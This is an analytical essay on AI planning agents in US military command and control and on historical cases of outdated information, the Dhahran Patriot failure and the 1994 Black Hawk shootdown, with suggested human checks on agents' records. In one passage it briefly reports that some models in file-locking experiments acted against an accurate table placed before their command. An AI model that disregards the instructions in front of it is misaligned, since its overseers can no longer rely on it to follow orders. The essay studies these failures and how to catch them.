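In the second sprint in 2025, AI tools produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Maj. Gen. Robert Claude as saying that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University, the Air Force's education command, gives a more favourable account, in which the software was as accurate as the human staff. The two accounts are compatible if the human staff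 also produced many unworkable plans.

In the third sprint, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one in-house team. According to Air Force figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

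This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% result prepared all the data beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The problems lasted an hour and fell outside the operators' normal training. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

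Ohlund attributed part of the gap to people forgetting or misremembering the briefing documents, whereas "The computer does not forget." The documents came to about 20 pages, and the model needed them for an hour. That much text fits easily in a language model's context window, so the sprint did not test whether the model would forget them.

The data preparation matters more for a plan that changes every day. Somebody can clean up 20 pages once, but to get the same performance on day 4, they would have to clean up each fragmentary order and batch of reports as it came in and enter every change in the right place. That is most of the work of keeping the plan current, so a high score on prepared data doesn't show whether an agent can do it.

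One part of the third sprint resembled an amendment. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff themselves announced effects such as closed airfields or delays. The Air Force published no separate result for how the tools handled these interruptions.

The latest sprint took place in July 2026. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes the task as building tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes a joint crew led by a Space Force officer, and government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools side by side. The organisers collected data on the operators' workload, but Edwards does not report a share of viable plans to compare with the 97%.

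### Agent Network

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has moved from experiments with AI agents towards continuous use. It unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026, and MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be decision-making and predictive targeting. The January 2026 strategy behind the project covers agents for tasks from campaign planning to strikes, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

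In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The department says commanders will be able to act on the "most current and accurate operational picture possible".

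Continuous scanning could reduce one kind of drift, though the most current report is not always the most accurate. If an agent that scanned continuously received the patrol's report of flood water at noon, it might warn the staff about the bridge trucks a minute later.

Much would depend on whether the agents keep notes between scans, and the department has not said whether they do. An agent that starts each scan from the source systems inherits their errors but adds few lasting ones of its own. If an agent instead stores its conclusions and reads them back the next day, it has the same loop as the college's virtual corps.

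The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It gave no results when it launched the project, and none seem to have appeared since. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official not directly involved in the project described great enthusiasm for building agents across the department, but conceded that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

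Some commentators want to go further and reorganise staffs around such tools. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that headquarters should shrink by cutting the work of producing information, starting with running estimates. It favours keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the results, and warns that fluent output may hide a weak assumption. A headquarters that hands over its estimates also loses a way to check the agent, because an estimate that an engineer officer keeps independently is one of the few things a staff can compare with the agent's version.

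### Next Generation Command and Control

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's replacement for its separate artillery, logistics and airspace systems. It puts their data into one shared layer, on which different applications run. The 4th Infantry Division tested it in the Ivy Sting events, which began in September 2025 and added new functions about every six weeks (Breaking Defense, 2025).

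A shared data layer would prevent some drift. In the river crossing, the engineers keep their eight-hour figure in their own running estimate, and the planners may go on using six hours. This mismatch couldn't arise if both read the same entry. But a wrong entry would then reach everyone at once, and agreement between two staff sections would no longer be evidence that a figure is right.

Early tests exposed more basic problems. At Ivy Sting 3, in December 2025, the division sent firing orders through NGC2 to artillery units on the move. The Washington Times (2025) reported that many worked, but one component could not handle some of the orders, apparently because they were too specific. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the software "not quite ready". Any structured record of a plan could have a similar weakness, because commanders can put almost anything in an order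 and the record has only the fields its designers thought of. For example, if the order is "cross only if the neighbouring brigade has reached the ridge", an agent that enters only the crossing time has already departed from it.

The largest test came in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Fort Irwin experiment that also included COA-GPT. About 10,000 people took part over ten days. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Ellis afterwards described NGC2 as "functional but not optimized" and that Army officials declared it ready to scale. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some parts of the prototype might not go forward.

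Ten days would be long enough to observe drift, and the event had an opposing force and real units, but the published results do not cover it. GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of American reporting, lists devices that overheated at about 43°C, drones that lost contact behind hills, and soldiers who laid wet shirts on satellite terminals to cool them.

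These faults also affect the plan, because a headquarters whose terminal shuts down for three hours keeps working from its last copy. When the link returns, the missed orders may arrive together or out of sequence. Computing power is also limited near the front, and both it and the available data vary widely there. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes an Army project manager who contrasts nearly unlimited computing at the strategic level with "an entirely different story" in a foxhole. A model small enough to run on a vehicle might well be the kind that handled superseded facts worst in the controlled experiments.

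Outdated entries are already a recognised problem in logistics. The U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* describes units' current reporting as fragmented and delayed. It presents NGC2 as the way to get a timely shared picture, but notes that using it to predict supply needs is still in development.

The Army is going ahead with NGC2. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Military Times, 2026) reported in October that the Army had begun delivering the software to I Corps, its headquarters for the Indo-Pacific, and had awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for applications. Anduril, the lead contractor, expects NGC2 to be in use across the corps by the end of 2027 (*NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*, Defense Daily), although *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the schedule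 depends on resources.

In November an officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn that the commander now gets the "rawest, most up-to-date data" (*Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, 2026). That may be true of sensor readings, but a plan also needs somebody to work out which orders still apply, and getting raw data faster isn't enough to do that.

### Plans that are supposed to update themselves

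Companies that sell planning software claim more for it than the armed forces do. Scale AI describes agents that test a plan overnight in thousands of simulations. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that this creates "living plans" that "self-heal as the battlefield changes".

They present no trial of a self-healing plan, and they do not say whether such plans are among the capabilities they consider promising but unproven or among those they consider ready for missions. Scale's own test, MA-Bench, suggests that self-healing plans are still unproven. A plan can repair itself only if it contains the signs that something has gone wrong, and models did worst on those parts of a brief.

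Software that repairs a plan automatically also needs limits on what it may change. If the road to site B floods, the software could offer the staff timings for another route to the same site, but only the division can move the crossing. Tadross and Jonker want commanders to set the intent and supervise the machine's logic instead of reviewing each piece of data, which makes it more important to decide beforehand which entries the software may change.

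Onebrief, one of the nine companies with an NGC2 contract, makes a narrower and more believable claim in *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes*, which describes planners in the 4th Infantry Division working much faster with its software. The company had engineers on site throughout to adjust the product in response to users' comments, and the software passed a security review before the division could use it on the network. Security reviewers look for ways to break into software, so their approval isn't evidence that it keeps a plan correct. The engineers may also have fixed problems that a staff would otherwise have had to live with, and a brigade four days into an operation with a failing satellite link can't count on their help.

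## Case reports of people and machines working from outdated information

Accounts of exercises rarely trace an outdated entry from its origin to its effects, but official investigators do, usually because people have died. The two investigations described here long predate AI agents. Army trainers have also described, in less detail, how staffs let their estimates go out of date.

Nobody can work out an error rate from such cases, because investigators study the times when outdated information ended in disaster. They don't report the times when somebody noticed the error before it did harm, or when it made no difference. The cases are useful for seeing how an error starts and why people who could correct it don't.

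### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged the missile did not. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, attributes the failure to the battery's software.

When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and looks only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

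Binary numbers can't express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals can't express a third. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, and Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value fell short by one part in 2^20, or 1,048,576. The error in the time was therefore the number of seconds since the last restart divided by 1,048,576.

| Hours running | Seconds running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
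|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28,800 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 72,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 360,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The 20% figure comes from Israeli recordings, and the other two shares follow from it because the shift grows in proportion to running time. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so it had probably been unable to track a Scud for more than 80 hours. The distances assume a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, and the missile would still have been well outside the gate.

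Because the error depends on the clock's reading, resetting the clock to zero removes it. Restarting the system did this in 60 to 90 seconds, so a crew that restarted every few hours would have kept the shift small without knowing the cause. Starting a fresh agent from the file of orders each morning would work in the same way, but it could lose notes worth keeping, whereas the Patriot had no use for its old clock readings.

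Skeel points out that the clock error should hardly have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by the same tiny proportion, the errors almost cancel. According to Skeel, they stopped cancelling after programmers improved the software to handle fast missiles. The programmers added a more accurate time conversion but did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the difference contained the whole error accumulated since the last restart. GAO does not mention this, and Skeel cites only "further inquiries" for it.

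If Skeel is right, a partly applied update did more harm than no update would have. Similarly, if every clock in a brigade ran ten minutes slow, the bridge trucks and the main column would still meet as planned, but if the staff corrected only the column's clock, the two would arrive ten minutes apart. An agent can cause this kind of failure by changing a figure in one entry but not in another, wherever entries mainly need to agree with each other.

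### Why the warning did not help

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. GAO gives the sequence:

- **11 February.** The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data.
- **16 February.** It released corrected software.
- **21 February.** It told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and that a software change was on its way.
- **25 February.** The Scud hit the barracks.
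- **26 February.** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The message did not define "very long". Officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detail. They also had not worked out the limit from the Israeli data, although a 20% shift after 8 hours scales directly to 50% after 20 hours. Crews reading the message couldn't tell whether the danger began at 20 hours or 200. Alpha Battery, the one in question, must have begun its final run by 21 February, so it may have received the warning when the run had hardly started. GAO does not say when the message reached it.

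A warning that an agent may become unreliable in long sessions would also be hard to act on. A staff would need to know after how many revision cycles to rebuild the record, and no published test gives that number for a military plan.

The oldest error was the designers' assumption that the Patriot would defend Europe against aircraft, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, battalions generally put their batteries in permanent positions to guard bases and cities, which made the assumption false months before the attack. The Project Office still relied on it in February, when it dismissed the Israeli experience as atypical.

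American commanders also lacked the data that would have exposed the error. The Patriot had no internal recorder, and they chose not to attach external recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, which is how the shift was discovered.

The range gate made the error harder to notice because the system discarded any echo from outside the gate, including the one that would have shown the prediction was wrong. An agent can miss a correction in the same way when it uses its notes to decide what to read. If the notes still give site A as the crossing, it may search the day's reports for the road to site A and never open the patrol's report about the road to site B.

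A correct clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that kept Iraqi aircraft away from the Kurds. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew warns and directs other aircraft, was controlling the area. An Air Force accident board completed its investigation in six weeks, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the board's work and the disciplinary proceedings that followed.

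Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio query with a code. For one type of query, called Mode I, two codes were in force at the time, one for flying outside the no-fly zone and one for flying inside it. The helicopters were inside the zone and still sending the outside code. That code was still in force, but it was wrong inside the zone, and the crews had to know to change codes when they crossed the boundary.

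Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had advised them it was wrong. Army pilots, one of whom had flown missions over Iraq for nine months, told Time that they had received only one code (Time calls it a frequency). They said they did not learn of the second until five days after the shootdown, when the Air Force revised its tasking order. If these pilots were right, the helicopter crews were following the orders they had, and the fault lay in how the orders were distributed.

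The F-15s were set to the inside code. The president of the accident board concluded that the helicopters' wrong code had prevented the fighters from getting a Mode I reply, but GAO found this conclusion mistaken. With the settings the lead pilot described, his system should have displayed any Mode I reply on several of his attempts, whatever the code. It should also have displayed replies in Mode II, for which the helicopters were using the correct codes. An Air Force analysis could not establish why the pilots saw no reply.

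The outdated code may therefore have had little to do with the deaths. It was a clear discrepancy with an obvious connection to the accident, and the board's president took it for a cause even though the board already had the evidence against that. A tester reading an agent's logs after a failure could make the same mistake by blaming the first superseded entry they find.

Other missed signals probably mattered more. The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had taken off and were heading further into the zone. About seven minutes before the shootdown, the AWACS equipment began to receive the helicopters' codes, at first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear these exchanges.

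Under another rule, no other aircraft was supposed to enter the zone until fighters had searched it, so a pilot who relied on the rule would take any aircraft already there for an intruder. The Army's helicopters flew there before the search anyway to visit Kurdish villages. The daily tasking order listed their flying times only with the words "as required", so the fighter pilots could not learn from it that the helicopters would be there first.

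### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a lieutenant colonel and himself a victim of friendly fire, writes that almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. He completes his general explanation with what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The procedures stay in force on paper while each group adapts its work to its circumstances. This becomes dangerous when groups that have adapted separately have to depend on each other.

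According to GAO's review, the written rules required fighter pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a particular officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop the intercept. The accident board's senior legal adviser told GAO that this reporting "may not have been common practice." About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored this officer's instructions to break off an intercept. In response, the director of operations told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final. He gave this directive orally, and the accident board never learned of it, although it took testimony from 137 witnesses.

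In state drift the record is wrong, whereas in practical drift people have stopped following a written rule that is right. Both problems could occur in an agent, since some models in the file-locking experiments acted against an accurate table placed just before their command. Checking the agent's record would reveal only state drift, so to find practical drift a staff would have to compare the agent's actions with what its record required.

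The officials who ran the operation emphasised discipline more than drift, telling GAO of earlier discipline problems among F-15 pilots and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had achieved the operation's only previous shootdown by a fighter. The lead pilot said his visual check of the helicopters lasted three to four seconds. A better record of friendly flights would have helped only if the pilots had taken the time to consult it.

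Before that day, crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident, but this record does not measure how often they worked from outdated information. By the Army pilots' account, they flew with the wrong code on every mission into the zone, and for a long time nothing happened to reveal it. An error rate based on accidents would have been close to zero, although by that account the rate of wrong codes for these helicopters was close to 100%.

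### Estimates put away after planning

Staffs in training have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. An Army officer writes in The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* that many staffs "tuck away" their running estimates after mission analysis, an early step in planning. He argues that a staff has to keep checking that its facts are still true, its forces are still available and its tasks are still relevant.

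All three fail in the river crossing. Order 1 changes the task by moving the site, order 3 changes the forces by replacing the bridging company, and the flood changes a fact about the road. If the engineer section had not updated its estimate after day 1, the estimate would be wrong in all three respects by noon on day 4. Building times, truck departures and the commander's choice between sites would all depend on that estimate.

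Staffs that maintain their estimates may still update them too seldom. Villanueva and colleagues criticise a meeting schedule that has sections update only once or twice a day. With two evenly spaced updates a day, a change waits an average of six hours to enter the estimate, and with one it waits twelve. Suppose the engineers update at 0600 and 1800, and the patrol reports the flood at noon on day 4. The bridge trucks, leaving at 1700, would set out an hour before the estimate showed the flooded road.

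They also suggest why estimates turn out poor. Junior staff may not know what the operation requires, commanders may not say what information they need, and the usual templates start with data and end with conclusions. Many figures that staffs present, such as a percentage for combat power, therefore don't inform any decision. These figures probably also go out of date unnoticed, because nobody acts on them and so nothing goes wrong when they are false.

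The observations come from people with long experience. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2*, a republication of the same paper, describes three of its contributors as trainers who observe division staffs, and states that one of the three had taken part in, planned or observed over 20 large exercises. But the contributors don't count the staffs or estimates, or measure how old the outdated entries were. Finding faults is also part of a trainer's job. Their account is good evidence that the problem is familiar, but gives little indication of how large it is or how often it changes the outcome of a fight.

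### Who can notice an error

In each case, somebody had the information that would have corrected the error, but the people who were acting either didn't receive it or didn't use it.

| Case | Outdated item | How long it lasted | What depended on it | Missed signal, and who had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | The assumption that batteries run for a few hours | Months; the last run exceeded the tracking limit for over 80 hours | Where the radar looked for a Scud | The Israeli data, at the Project Office |
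| Northern Iraq | The code for outside the zone | Unknown, probably many months | One of the ways for fighters to recognise the helicopters | The helicopters' codes and route, on the AWACS |
| Running estimates | Facts, forces and tasks as they stood during planning | Half a day to the rest of the operation | Timings and the commander's decisions | Any later report that contradicts the estimate, in another section's files |

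A staff benefits from having several people who may notice a discrepancy. An engineer who remembers saying eight hours objects when the planner says six. If four officers each independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error in a given cycle, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them noticed it. If three of them relied on the fourth to check, the chance would stay at 30%.

The shootdown was closer to the second situation. According to the board's legal adviser, the pilots had reason to believe that the officer aboard the AWACS was listening. He was, but he did not intervene because he didn't expect them to fire so soon. The lead pilot took his wingman's "Tally two" as confirmation that the helicopters were Iraqi, but the wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each had a chance to stop the attack but left some of the checking to someone else.

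An agent's record may be the only copy unless officers keep some estimates of their own. They could do this for the few most important entries and compare their figures with the agent's before reading what it wrote. This would take time that the agent was supposed to save.

An agent has a different advantage because software can compare its record with the full log of orders at any hour, even after every new message. A staff could do this by hand but would seldom have time with a new amendment arriving every half day.

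Checking settings against a log of orders finds only conflicts with orders in that log. If the Army pilots received only one code, comparing their settings with their own orders would have shown no difference, because the second code was in Air Force documents. Numbering the orders wouldn't have helped either, since a unit that isn't on the distribution list sees no gap in the numbers. The shift at Dhahran didn't involve an outdated order, and only a measurement from outside the system could reveal it.

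Software can also save every version of an agent's record, which would make it much easier to find out when an error began. After the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first query had produced a friendly reply in Mode IV, the secure identification mode. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an anomaly in the system. The president of the board told GAO that differences between the two accounts made it hard to tell how often the pilot had queried the helicopters. With saved versions of a plan, a staff could see in which cycle 0400 became 1600 and what the agent had read just before the change.

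An error needs to be noticed before somebody acts on the entry. One of the first corrections after the shootdown required every aircrew to confirm by voice, before entering the zone, that its Mode IV identification worked. A staff could ask for a similar check before each step that is hard to reverse. For the bridge trucks, the agent would reread the orders and the latest road reports at, say, 1500 on day 4, and an officer would confirm the route before the trucks left at 1700.
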